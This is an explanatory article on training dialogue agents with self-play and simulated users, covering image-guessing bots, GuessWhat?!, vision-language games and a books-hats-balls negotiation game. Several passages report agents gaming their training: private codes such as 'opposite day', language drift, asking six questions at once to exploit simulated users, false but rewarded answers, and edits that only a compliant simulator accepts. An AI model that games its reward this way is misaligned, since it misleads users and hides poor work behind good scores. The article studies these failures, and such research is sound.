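# Training dialogue agents by self-play and with simulated users: visual dialogue and negotiation

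## Why dialogue agents are trained with simulated partners

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, for instance to book a flight, answer questions about a photograph or bargain over a price. Most today are neural networks, which first learn by imitation. In this stage, called supervised pretraining, developers give the network recorded human conversations and adjust it until it predicts well what the person said next. A second stage, called reinforcement learning, often follows, in which the agent learns by trial and error. It converses, a program scores the result, and a training rule makes the agent more likely to repeat choices that preceded a high score.

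A dialogue agent that learns by trial and error needs a partner to talk to. People are slow and expensive, so developers usually use a second program instead. The practice goes back to telephone information systems of around 2000. In 2017, two research groups extended it to agents that compose their own sentences. One group used a game in which a bot questions another about a hidden image, and the other used a game in which two agents divide a set of objects. Assistants built on large language models now learn in the same way. One reason, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), is that language models do worse over several turns of conversation than on single-turn tests. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes practice environments with simulated users for persuasion, travel planning and clarifying vague requests.

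### What imitation leaves out

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out an oddity in how researchers had been training networks to answer a series of questions about an image. At each round the network received the image, the human conversation so far and the next human question, and had to produce the answer that the human had given. Its own answer was then "thrown away", and the next round used the human's answer instead. If the network answers "two dogs" where the person said "one dog", the next question in a live conversation might well be about the second dog. In training, the next question is the one somebody asked after hearing "one dog", so the network never experiences the consequences of its mistake. Training on the dataset can't avoid this, because the dataset contains only the questions people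 asked in the original conversations.

How much this can cost depends on the length of the conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a bound. Let $\varepsilon_i$ measure how far the agent's choices at turn $i$ differ from those of the speakers in the transcripts, let $H$ be the number of turns and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward for one turn. The difference between the total reward that the agent can expect and the total that those speakers would get is then at most

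$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i .$$

An error at turn $i$ changes the history on which every later turn builds, so it counts $H-i$ times. If the errors are all the same size, they total $15\varepsilon$ over five turns and $55\varepsilon$ over ten. These totals are upper bounds, and an agent that recovers from its errors will lose much less. But an agent can't learn to recover from transcripts that contain no errors. In Wang and colleagues' example, a tutoring program makes a small error and the pupil objects, but the program was trained only on lessons that went well.

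A second weakness of imitation is that even a perfect copy would reproduce what people usually say, which may not serve the agent's goal. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 human negotiations and trained networks to imitate them. The networks wrote fluently but gave in too easily, partly because there are fewer ways to word an acceptance than a counter-offer, so any single acceptance tends to be the likelier reply. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) had already made the general point that supervised learning on a fixed set of dialogues can recover the most frequent strategy, but the best strategy may not occur in the set at all.

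### Conversation as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning requires describing a conversation as a series of decisions. The state is the information available to the agent, usually the conversation so far plus anything private, such as the image or a list of what each object is worth to the agent. The action is the next message or, in a finer description, the next word. The policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. The reward is a number from the scoring program, and an episode is one complete conversation. The partner is part of the environment because its reply turns one state into the next, so choosing a training partner means choosing the environment in which the agent learns. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls the user the environment's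 transition function.

The training rule behind much of this work is policy gradient, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced under the name REINFORCE. The agent samples an action from its policy, receives a reward, and changes its weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

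The last factor is the change in the weights that would make the sampled action more likely. The rule moves the weights in that direction if the reward $r$ exceeded a baseline $b$, and in the opposite direction if it fell short, while $\alpha$ scales the step. Williams proved that on average these steps move towards higher expected reward, even though nobody supplies the right answer.

The baseline is commonly a running average of past rewards. In *Lecture 20*, Grosse and Ba show why it is needed with a case where a wrong answer earns 10 and a right one 11. Without a baseline, the rule makes both answers more likely, the right one only slightly more so than the wrong one. As a worked example, suppose an agent with one weight $w$ makes a counter-offer with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$ and otherwise accepts. Williams's rule is then $\Delta w=\alpha(r-b)(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 for a counter-offer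 and 0 for an acceptance. In this example, $p=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$, and counter-offers earn 8 points and acceptances 6.

- With $b=0$, a counter-offer changes $w$ by $0.1\times 8\times 0.5=+0.40$, and an acceptance by $0.1\times 6\times(-0.5)=-0.30$.
- With $b=7$, a counter-offer changes $w$ by $0.1\times 1\times 0.5=+0.05$, and an acceptance by $0.1\times(-1)\times(-0.5)=+0.05$.

The average change is $+0.05$ in both cases. The baseline stops the changes from swinging back and forth, so every sample pushes towards the better move.

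A conversation adds a difficulty because the agent chooses many words before it receives any reward. Williams's version for whole episodes multiplies the update for every choice by the one final reward. The "hello" that opened a successful negotiation therefore gets as much credit as the offer that won it, and only averaging over many conversations can separate their effects. The need for so many conversations is also why supervised pretraining comes first. A network with random weights would hardly ever produce an English sentence, let alone one that earns a reward.

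### People as partners, and their first replacements

Agents can learn from live conversations with people, but only within narrow limits. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes one such agent, NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. Its dialogue manager, the component that decides what the system does next, chose between open and narrow questions and decided when to confirm the speech recogniser's output with the caller. In 311 calls by 54 AT&T employees, it made these choices at random. The researchers used the calls to estimate how people responded to each choice, computed the best policy, and tested it on 21 new callers. The task completion rate rose from 52% to 64%, a difference just short of the usual threshold of statistical significance. To learn from so few calls, the researchers had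 to represent every conversation using only 62 possible states, 42 of which offered a choice between two actions. They also had to vet each option beforehand so that random choices would never produce a nonsensical conversation. An agent that picks every word from a vocabulary of thousands has far more states and actions to learn about, and its early attempts would frustrate the people talking to it.

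Other groups replaced the human callers with simulated users. By 2006 Schatzmann and colleagues described simulation as the preferred approach: developers fitted a statistical model of the user to recorded dialogues, and the dialogue manager then practised on the model for as long as they liked. English and Heeman (2005), in *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants*, objected that such a model takes much handcrafting and biases the system towards policies that people would have designed anyway. They trained both sides together instead. Two agents, each with private preferences such as wanting a lamp if there was a red couch, had to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room. They could propose, accept, reject, inform each other of a preference or yield the turn. Each pair of policies practised on 40,000 dialogues, compared with 311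 for NJFun. At one of the best reward settings, 63% of the pairs reached the top score, and the rest fell short mostly because their dialogues ran too long. The best pairs nearly matched a good handcrafted strategy. English and Heeman tested them with handcrafted partners but not with people.

Das and colleagues cite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as the inspiration for their image-guessing project. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training a network to predict human players' moves from 30 million positions, then improving it by policy gradient in games against earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to predict human moves. This training, together with a search procedure and a second network that evaluated positions,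 produced AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Lewis and colleagues also trained their agents first by imitation and then by reward.

### Fixed partners, joint training and simulated users

A fixed partner is a model that doesn't change while the agent trains against it. Lewis and colleagues used a fixed copy of the model they had trained to imitate human dialogue. The main advantage is that the agent's environment stays the same, as Williams's proof assumes. A partner trained only on human dialogues also gives the agent some incentive to keep using language the partner can interpret. But a fixed partner can't adapt to the agent's tactics. If it compromises too readily, the agent will learn to be stubborn, and more training against the same partner won't correct this.

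In joint training both partners learn, so each can adjust to what the other does well, and together they may find strategies that occur in no transcript. They may also find conventions that no person shares. Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play*, showed this with a very simple dialogue. A passenger bot wants to go to one of two cafés, Starbucks or Peet's, and names one; a driver bot then drives to one. If the driver goes to the wrong café, both bots lose 1 point. If it goes to the right one, both gain 1.1 points when the passenger named that café and 1.0 when it named the other. With plain policy gradient, 97 of 100 training runs, of 27,000 dialogues each, ended in truthful naming. The other three ended in what the researchers call "opposite day", in which the passenger names the café it doesn't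 want and the driver correctly goes to the other one. A more elaborate policy-gradient method produced this code in 16 of 100 runs, despite the bonus for truthfulness.

Neither bot could have abandoned the code on its own without losing reward. The researchers computed seven such equilibria in this game, including one in which both bots choose almost at random and earn about 0.02 on average. Each bot also faces a changing environment because the other is learning too. Silver and colleagues reduced the same problem in Go by drawing opponents at random from earlier versions of the network, so that it would not overfit to its latest version. When bots have a whole English vocabulary instead of two café names, the freedom to invent codes leads to language drift, the gradual loss of human grammar, meaning or usage.

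A simulated user plays a customer with a goal, such as booking a flight to Madrid on a certain date, and the agent has to find out what that goal is. Early simulated users followed rules or an agenda of things still to say, while many current ones are language models instructed to play the customer. By practising with them, an agent can learn to ask questions, confirm details and handle vague requests across as many goals as the designers supply, but not to handle behaviour that the designers or their data left out. Simulated users also usually stay fixed during training, but their goals make practice with them different from practice against a copy of the agent.

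### Shared and private rewards

The image-guessing game is fully cooperative. Both bots receive the same reward, and Das and colleagues note that they can be treated as a single agent whose two halves communicate through language. They compare the game to a signalling game from economics, where a sender sees which of $N$ situations holds and sends one of $N$ signals, and a receiver must respond with the matching action. Any one-to-one code solves that game perfectly. With two situations there are two such codes, the truthful one and its reverse, and with ten there are 3,628,800. Because the shared reward depends only on success, it gives the bots no reason to use English rather than another code that works equally well.

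In the negotiation game, each agent has its own values for the objects and cannot see the other's. Both get nothing if they fail to record the same deal, so both want to agree, but each wants terms that favor itself. An agent can therefore benefit from hiding what it wants. Private information alone does not create this incentive. English and Heeman's furniture buyers also had private preferences, but they were scored jointly, so they had good reason to disclose them.

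Go is purely competitive, since one player's win is the other's loss. In a two-player game like this, a strategy that does well against its strongest possible opponent does at least as well against any other, including a person. This is why AlphaGo could train by self-play and then beat a human champion. The guarantee does not extend to the conversation games. A code that works perfectly between two bots is useless with a partner who does not know it, and hard bargaining that wins against a compliant program may drive a person to walk away. AlphaGo was therefore a good precedent for the order of training, but a weak one for expecting improvements between bots to carry over to conversations with people.

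### Optimising against a program

Training rewards the agent for whatever works on its partner, including behaviour that works only because the partner is a program. Schatzmann and colleagues describe dialogue managers that learned to ask for the origin, destination, date, time, airline and seat preference all in one turn. The simulated users answered all six questions, because none of them modelled how people react to so many questions at once. Strategies learned from a poor user model scored well when tested on that model and failed on better ones.

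Wang and colleagues bound this gap in the same form as before. If $\delta_i$ measures how far the simulator's reply at turn $i$ differs from a real user's, the agent's simulated score can differ from its real one by up to $R_{\max}\sum_i (H-i)\,\delta_i$. In their example, a writing assistant proposes a bad edit that a person would reject, but a compliant simulator accepts it with compliments, so the assistant learns to make bad edits. The bound applies to a single given policy. Training tends to widen the gap because it searches through many policies and favours those that the simulator overrates.

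Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant by reinforcement learning against different simulated users, then asked 283 people which assistant they preferred. The copy trained with a language model told to play a user earned more reward during training, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with a model fitted to real users' messages to the original 58% of the time.

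## The image-guessing game between two bots

Das and colleagues devised a game for two players, a questioner called Q-BOT and an answerer called A-BOT. The answerer sees a photograph, while the questioner sees only a one-sentence caption, such as "Two zebra are walking around their pen at the zoo", and has to find out what else the photograph shows. Captions cover only the most prominent things, so a great many photographs would fit this caption. The questioner might ask whether there are people in the shot or clouds in the sky. Each game lasts ten questions and ten answers.

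After every answer, the questioner guesses the hidden photograph by predicting its feature vector, a list of 4,096 numbers that an image-recognition network called VGG-16 can compute from any photograph. Photographs with similar contents tend to get similar vectors. A program then measures how far the prediction is from the true vector. This requires no human labels, so the bots can use any photograph and play as many games as computing time allows.

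Both bots first learned by imitating the human conversations in VisDial, which cover 68,000 photographs with ten questions and answers about each. The people in those conversations had the same roles as the bots, but they were only chatting. Testoni, Shekhar and colleagues point out in *The Devil is in the Details* that these people never had to pick the photograph out of a set. A bot that copies them perfectly will ask the questions a curious person would ask, which aren't necessarily the ones that identify an image.

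### Why the bots must use words

Das and colleagues required the two bots to communicate in words to block a shortcut. If the bots could exchange vectors, the answerer could ignore every question and send the photograph's feature vector, which the questioner would copy as its prediction. The pair would then score perfectly without learning to converse. Words also let people read the transcripts and take the place of either bot.

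Bots that have to use words could still develop a code. Their vocabulary had 7,826 entries, which allows about 61 million two-word answers, far more than the number of photographs in the collection, so each photograph could have its own pair of words. Das and colleagues saw private codes appear in a small game with invented symbols. In the game with photographs, only the bots' earlier training on human conversations gives them a reason to use English words in their usual sense.

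### A reward for getting closer

Write $y$ for the true feature vector, $\hat y_t$ for the questioner's prediction after round $t$, and $\ell$ for the distance between two vectors. The prediction $\hat y_0$ comes from the caption alone. In round $t$ both bots receive the reward

$$r_t=\ell(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\ell(\hat y_t,y),$$

which is positive if the exchange brought the prediction closer to the truth and negative if it led the questioner astray. Suppose the distance is 10 after the caption, then 7, 8 and 6 after three rounds.

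| After | Distance | Reward for the round | Sum of this and later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Round 2 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The rewards add up to $3-1+2=4$, which is the drop in distance from 10 to 6. The distances in between always cancel, so the bots can't raise their total by moving away from the answer and then returning to it.

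Williams's rule for whole episodes would multiply the update for every question and answer by this total of 4, even in round 2, where the prediction got worse. Das and colleagues found that this didn't separate good exchanges from bad ones within a dialogue, so they updated the bots after each round using only that round's reward, which is −1 for round 2.

The rule that Das and colleagues chose in effect turns a conversation into ten one-question games, so the bots don't learn to ask questions that help only in later rounds. Suppose the second question was whether the animals are indoors, and the answer moved the prediction slightly the wrong way but made a very revealing third question possible. The update still makes the second question less likely. A common compromise credits each round with its own reward and all later ones, which gives round 2 a credit of +1 in the last column of the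 table.

### One training step

The questioner uses three recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running internal state. The first condenses each question-and-answer pair into a single vector, the second combines these vectors into a record of the dialogue so far, and the third writes the next question from that record. A single layer, called the prediction network, uses the same record to guess the photograph's feature vector. The answerer has a similar structure, but it also receives the photograph's features and has no prediction network.

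1. The questioner samples a question $q_t$ word by word until it produces a stop symbol.
2. The answerer samples an answer $a_t$ in the same way.
3. Both add the exchange to their records, and the questioner makes a new prediction.
4. The program computes $r_t$ from the old and new distances.
5. All the networks change their weights.

For the two speaking networks, with weights $\theta_Q$ and $\theta_A$, the change in its simplest form is

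$$\Delta\theta_Q=\alpha\,r_t\,\nabla\log\pi_Q(q_t\mid s^Q),\qquad \Delta\theta_A=\alpha\,r_t\,\nabla\log\pi_A(a_t\mid s^A),$$

where $s^Q$ is the caption and the conversation so far, and $s^A$ also contains the photograph and the new question. If the distance fell from 10 to 7, each word of the question and of the answer becomes more likely in proportion to 3. There is no baseline in these formulas. Das and colleagues left it out because, after pretraining, the rewards already fall on both sides of zero.

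The prediction network is trained without trial and error, by ordinary supervised learning that continues throughout the reinforcement stage. Its output is a vector rather than a sampled word, and the program has the correct vector, so calculus gives the exact direction in which each weight should change to reduce the distance between the two.

Because the bots share a reward, a sensible question followed by a wrong answer counts against both. Over many games, questions the answerer handles badly earn less reward than questions it handles well, however useful they would be to a person. Das and colleagues report that the trained questioner moved away from the questions people ask towards those its partner could answer.

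### From human transcripts to free conversation

Pretraining took 15 passes through the human conversations. The researchers then introduced free conversation gradually, because one bad question or answer near the start could take the remaining rounds far from anything in the transcripts. In the first pass after pretraining, the bots imitated the human speakers for nine rounds and conversed freely only in the tenth. In the next pass they imitated eight rounds and conversed freely in two, and so on until all ten rounds were free.

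At that point, according to the supplement by Das and colleagues, a captioning program replaced the human caption writers, and the bots trained for five more passes on its captions. The captions had been the last human contribution, so the supply of practice games was now unlimited.

### What the bots learned

The main test used about 9,500 photographs that the bots had not seen in training. After each round, the program ranked all of them by their distance from the questioner's prediction. The percentile rank is the share of photographs farther from the prediction than the true one. At round 10, the jointly trained pair scored more than 3 percentile points higher than the pair trained only by imitation. Testoni and colleagues calculate that with 9,628 test photographs, one point equals about 96 places, and a score of 95 puts the true photograph at about number 481. The gain is therefore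 large, but the questioner is still far from identifying the right photograph.

Das and colleagues also trained pairs in which only one bot kept learning after pretraining, and pairs in which only the prediction network stayed fixed. All of these pairs did worse than the pair in which everything learned, which suggests that some of the gain comes from the bots adjusting to each other.

In a game whose caption described a man riding a skateboard down a ramp, the imitation-trained questioner asked "What color are his shoes?" five times in a row and got the answer "Black" each time. The jointly trained questioner asked about his helmet, the weather and other people, and repeated itself only late in the conversation. For the imitation-trained pair, and for every pair with a fixed part, the guesses improved for two or three rounds and then got worse, even though the questioner had more information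 by then. Only the fully trained pair avoided this decline.

The answers also became more specific. Human answers vary a great deal, so a network that imitates them does reasonably well by hedging, and the pretrained answerer often produced "I can't tell". That answer earns no reward because it doesn't help the questioner. But the more specific answers weren't always true. For a kitchen scene with a cat, where the person had mentioned a knife block and recipe binders, the jointly trained answerer listed "Toilet, toilet, toilet and top of toilet paper". In another game, with a caption about a cracker with cheese, the questioner asked what kind of donut it was, and the answerer replied that it was plain with sugar. The reward depends on whether the questioner's prediction moves closer to the image, so a false statement is penalized only if it moves the prediction farther away.

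A separate test measured how well the answerer imitated people. For each human question, the answerer ranked 100 candidate answers by the probability it assigned them, and was scored on the rank of the answer the person had given. Joint training improved the mean rank only from 21.83 to 21.54, and slightly worsened the mean reciprocal rank, from 0.436 to 0.428. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the rank, so it depends mostly on how often the human answer comes at or near the top. For example, ranks of 1 and 5 score 0.6, while two ranks of 3 score only 0.33, although both pairs average 3.

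The researchers got a better result by keeping the questioner fixed and training the answerer on the image-guessing reward and the imitation of human answers at the same time. This variant improved on the best earlier mean rank by 0.7 places, or 3%. Its answers fell between those of the pretrained and jointly trained answerers. For example, when asked how old some men were, the pretrained answerer said it couldn't tell, the jointly trained one said they were teenagers, and this one said "Middle aged". The human answer was 30.

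Das and colleagues also showed people a finished conversation and 16 photographs and asked for their five best guesses. The true photograph's mean rank was 3.70 with the pretrained bots' conversations and 2.73 with those of the jointly trained bots, while the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.518 to 0.622. The jointly trained bots' English therefore kept enough of its usual meaning for readers to use it. This was an easier test than live play because the readers took no part in the conversations.

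### How much of the score comes from the caption

Testoni and colleagues reran the released code and measured the score before the first question. From the caption alone, the imitation-trained questioner already reached a percentile rank of 89.11, and ten rounds of conversation added about 2 points. The jointly trained questioner started at 95.72 and ended slightly lower, at 95.43 in one of the paper's tables and 94.19 in another. Its whole advantage was therefore present before the conversation began, most likely because the prediction network and the networks that feed it had become better at turning captions into feature vectors.

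Testoni and colleagues then built a simpler questioner and trained it only by imitation. It received the caption again in every round, just as a person can reread it. Without any reinforcement learning, it matched the jointly trained bots, reaching 95.54 after ten rounds. When they replaced the caption-reading part with a sentence encoder already trained on other text, the caption alone gave 96.90, more than their questioner got from a caption and a full conversation.

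Better questions can still help. Testoni and colleagues cite a questioner that keeps an approximate model of the answerer and calculates which question should yield the most information. Its score rose from 88.50 with only the caption to 97.45 after ten rounds. The weakness was therefore partly in the questions the 2017 bots asked and partly in what their prediction network could extract from the answers. The human readers' judgments are better evidence that the conversations themselves had improved, since they found the jointly trained bots' transcripts more useful than the pretrained bots' transcripts.

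### GuessWhat?!, a game with yes-or-no answers

*GuessWhat?!* (2016), by Harm de Vries, Florian Strub and colleagues, describes a related game. Both players see the same photograph, but only one, the oracle, knows which object in it is the target. The other, the questioner, asks questions that the oracle answers with yes, no or not applicable. When the questioner is ready to guess, it receives a list of the objects and picks one.

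Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, used three networks: a question generator, an oracle that answers the questions, and a guesser that picks the object at the end. All three first learned from a dataset of about 155,000 human games. The researchers then kept the oracle and the guesser fixed and trained the question generator further by policy gradient, in games of up to eight questions. The reward was 1 if the guesser picked the right object and 0 otherwise.

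This reward is harder to learn from than the distance reward, because a lost game doesn't show which question went wrong. But it measures exactly the players' goal, and every question in a won game gets credit, including those that only prepared for a later one. To make training more stable, Strub and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate the chance of winning from the conversation so far, and used its estimate as the baseline. A question then becomes more probable only if the game ended better than the network had estimated.

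On photographs that were new to the networks, the score rose from 45.0 for the pretrained questioner to 62.0 for the trained one. Strub and colleagues express these scores as percentages of human performance. People find the object in 84.4% of games, so the pretrained questioner would have won about 38% of its games and the trained one about 52%. These figures apply when the network samples its words at random from its policy. When the researchers instead searched for the most probable question each time, the trained network scored only 53.2, barely above the pretrained network's 53.0. One reason is that the search almost never ended the conversation, because another question beginning "Is it" was nearly always more probable than stopping.

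The trained questioner stopped after 4.1 questions on average, although the reward did not penalize long games. Strub and colleagues think the guesser may be the cause, because extra questions with unreliable answers lowered its accuracy. The questioner sometimes stopped too early, especially when the photograph contained many objects of the same kind.

The questioner's choice of questions also depended on what its partner could answer. The oracle network received only the question and the target's category and position, not the photograph, so it could reliably say whether the target was a person or on the left but could only guess whether it was red. After training, the questioner mostly asked about categories and positions, and the number of different words it used across the test games fell from 2,893 to 1,194. With a human partner, who can see colours, this strategy leaves useful questions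 unasked. The partner stayed fixed here, which shows that the questioner can adapt to a partner's limitations without joint training.

As with the other game, later work weakened the case for reinforcement learning. Testoni and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Shekhar and colleagues in which the questioner and guesser learned together by supervised training, partly on conversations they had generated themselves. The two agents' success was comparable to that of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

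### Vision-language models that learn by playing

By 2025 researchers no longer had to build and pretrain special networks for such games, because a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) could play from written instructions. In 2017 the aim was a bot that converses well about pictures, but the newer projects use games mainly as practice and then test the model on other visual tasks.

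The closest successor to the Q-BOT and A-BOT game comes from Google DeepMind. In *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement*, Konyushkova, Kaplanis and colleagues (2025) had two copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash play it with a small set of images. The describer sees one image. The guesser sees four, asks up to three questions, and guesses which one the describer sees. It gets no caption, so its only information about the target comes from the conversation.

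Konyushkova and colleagues used a simpler training method than policy gradient. They kept only the conversations that ended in a correct guess and trained the model to imitate its own side of them. In the first round this is close to Williams's rule with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and no baseline, since only the moves from won games become more likely. With four images a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so they also put the target in each of the four positions in turn and kept the conversation only if the guesser found it every time.

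By this strict count, the original model won 18.4% of games with one collection of photographs, and the retrained model won 23.6%. The gain was larger outside the game, where accuracy on yes-or-no questions about unrelated photographs rose from 73.0% to 83.4%. Accuracy on counting questions stayed at 56%, though training on a second collection of photographs, many with descriptions that mention numbers, raised it to 58.3%. Games with four images gave the best result. Games with two were easy to win and gave plenty of data, while games with eight left only 34 question-answer pairs to learn from.

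The researchers also tried frames from videos of a two-armed robot, where the two images in a game came from the same task. To tell them apart, the guesser had to ask how far the task had progressed, for instance whether a drawer was open. After one cycle of play and retraining, the model's accuracy at judging whether the robot had succeeded rose from 56.5% to 69.5%, and after a second cycle it reached 73.0%. A comparison model that wrote and answered its own questions about single frames, without playing the game, reached 67.0%. Its questions were mostly about which objects were present. So most of the gain came from exposure to robot images, and a few points came from the game itself.

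A model trained only on the describer's answers judged the robot's success almost as well as one trained on both roles, at 68%, but it won only 17.9% of games, against 40.2%. Without better questions, there would have been few good conversations to train on in a second cycle. Konyushkova and colleagues add that the gains levelled off quickly and that the agents might learn to win through meaningless conversations, for example by asking about the colour of single pixels or inventing a private vocabulary. Filtering by success would not remove such conversations.

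*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced cooperation with competition, using a game based on the party game "Who is the spy?". The same model plays all five roles. Four civilians see an image, and a spy gets a blank one. They take turns giving clues about the image for two rounds, and the spy has to invent plausible clues from what the others reveal. Then the civilians vote on who the spy is. Civilians need to give clues specific enough to avoid suspicion but not so exact that they help the spy.

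The reward for the clues depends on the votes. Let $v_s$ be the number of votes against the spy and $\bar v_c$ the average number against a civilian. The spy receives

$$r_s=-\beta\,(v_s-\bar v_c),$$

and the civilians share the opposite amount, with a deduction for those who drew more votes than the other civilians and a bonus for those who drew fewer. In the experiments $\beta$ was 0.1. If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for another civilian, $\bar v_c$ is 0.25 and the spy gets −0.275. The wrongly suspected civilian gets about −0.006 and the other three about 0.094 each, so everything sums to zero.

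A correct vote earns a separate reward of +1, a wrong vote −1, and an answer that the spy's identity is unclear −0.5. Wang, Liu and colleagues intend the last option to encourage the model to admit uncertainty. But the incentive is weak because a civilian has four others to suspect, so a random vote earns $0.25-0.75=-0.5$ on average, the same as abstaining. Even a slight hunch makes voting the better choice.

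Training switches to clues when the civilians find the spy too easily and to voting when they fail too often. The objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. Wang, Liu and colleagues include it partly to prevent degenerate clues. A model with 7 billion parameters raised its win rate against its untrained self from 50% to 71%. After training on 2,000 computer-drawn scenes, its average score on six tests of mathematical and logical reasoning with images rose from 41.1% to 44.3%, compared with 43.0% for the best competing method. On one of those tests, alternating between clues and votes scored about 2 points higher than practising clues alone and 1 point higher than practising votes alone.

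Two projects from 2026 keep the roles of questioner and answerer but drop the hidden image, so the answerer has to solve a problem rather than inform a partner. Both projects need a way to determine which answers are right. In *V-Zero* (2026), a questioner writes multiple-choice questions about unlabelled images, aiming for ones at the edge of the answerer's ability, and the answerer's most frequent response over several attempts counts as correct. This rule rewards any mistake the model makes most of the time. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) avoids the problem by using program-generated videos. The program's record of events determines the correct answer, and the answerer also has to cite the moments in the video that support it. A single network plays both roles in *Tempo-Zero*, so it can easily misread a scene in the same way when asking and when answering, but its misreadings don't affect the record.

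## The negotiation game over books, hats and balls

Q-BOT and A-BOT share a reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI research laboratory, built a game in which each player has its own reward. Two players see the same pile of five to seven books, hats and balls, and divide it by exchanging messages in ordinary English. Each also privately sees what one book, one hat and one ball are worth to it. When one player signals that the two have a deal, both separately record who gets what. If the records match, each player scores the value of the objects it gets. If they differ, both score zero. After ten turns the players may also stop without a deal, which gives both zero.

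The private values follow three rules. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each player, every type of object is worth something to at least one of them, and at least one type is worth something to both. The last rule guarantees a conflict, because each player needs all the objects of any type they both value to score 10. But the players usually value the types differently, so they can find good trades. Researchers still use the game. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes language models that practise it with objectives ranging from fully cooperative to strictly competitive.

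### How people play it

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the 5,808 human dialogues. They earned 15 cents per dialogue and 5 cents more for a maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, or about 50 words in all.

These workers scored 6.0 on average. Lewis and colleagues also measured the agreement rate, which is the share of negotiations in which both sides record the same deal, and the share of deals that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would help one side without hurting the other. The workers' agreement rate was 80.1%, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto optimal.

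A failure rate of one in five is high for a game in which almost any deal is better than none. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, paid people for every point they earned in a version without free language, in which players took turns proposing divisions. Of 483 games between two people, 482 ended in a deal, so people rarely fail because of the division problem itself. The failures on Mechanical Turk probably had more to do with misread messages, mismatched records and stakes of a few cents.

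### One network for both sides of the conversation

Lewis and colleagues turned each human dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's point of view. Each example starts with six numbers that give the count and private value of each type of object. The words of the conversation follow in order, with markers that show which turns the player wrote and which they read. The example ends with the division the player recorded.

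A recurrent network learns to predict each word from the six numbers and all the words before it, including the partner's. An agent needs to produce only its own sentences to play, but predicting the partner's replies as well lets the network simulate the rest of a conversation. The partner's values are not among its inputs, so the simulated partner replies as a typical Mechanical Turk worker would, given the conversation so far.

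A separate part of the network reads the finished conversation in both directions and predicts the division. It considers only divisions that give every object to exactly one player. With one book, two hats and three balls, there are $2\times3\times4=24$ of these, few enough for the network to check them all.

This agent, called the imitation agent, speaks by sampling one word at a time, after squaring the ratio between any two words' probabilities. A word twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable, so the agent picks odd words less often.

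### Practice against a partner that never changes

In the reinforcement stage, the imitation agent practised against a fixed copy of itself. Lewis and colleagues had found that updating both copies made them drift from human language. In 2017 the press turned this finding into a story about a secret language.

After each conversation, every word that the learning agent wrote receives the credit

$$R(x_t)=\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu),$$

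where $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ is the running mean of its earlier scores, $T$ is the length of the conversation in words and $t$ is the position of the word. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.95. This credit takes the place of $r-b$ in Williams's rule.

If the running mean is 6, a deal worth 8 gives the last word a credit of $+2$ and a word ten places earlier $2\times0.95^{10}\approx1.2$. In a conversation of 50 words, the opening word gets about 0.15. Williams's undiscounted rule would give every word 2. The discount therefore makes the agent learn mostly from the closing moves, which are more likely to have decided the outcome, and learn little about how to open.

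A failed negotiation gives $0-6=-6$, a signal three times as large as the good deal's and opposite in sign. In principle, this reward teaches an agent to avoid demands that make its partner walk away, but the agent can learn this only if its partner sometimes does walk away over them.

Training took 4,086 simulated conversations. After every four reinforcement updates, the researchers made one supervised update on human dialogues to keep the agent's language close to people's. They tracked drift by measuring the agent's perplexity on human messages. A perplexity of 5 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among five equally likely words. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86 during the reinforcement stage, so the agent's language drifted only slightly.

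### Looking ahead with rollouts

The second improvement needs no further training. Before sending a message, the agent considers several candidates and simulates how the conversation would end after each.

1. The network samples 10 candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, it continues the conversation to the end five times, writing both sides' words.
3. It reads off the division that each simulated conversation leads to and computes the agent's own score.
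4. It multiplies this score by the probability that the network assigns to that division. If the words leave the deal unclear, the two sides may record different things and get nothing, so the factor lowers the value of vague endings.
5. It averages the five results and sends the candidate with the highest average.

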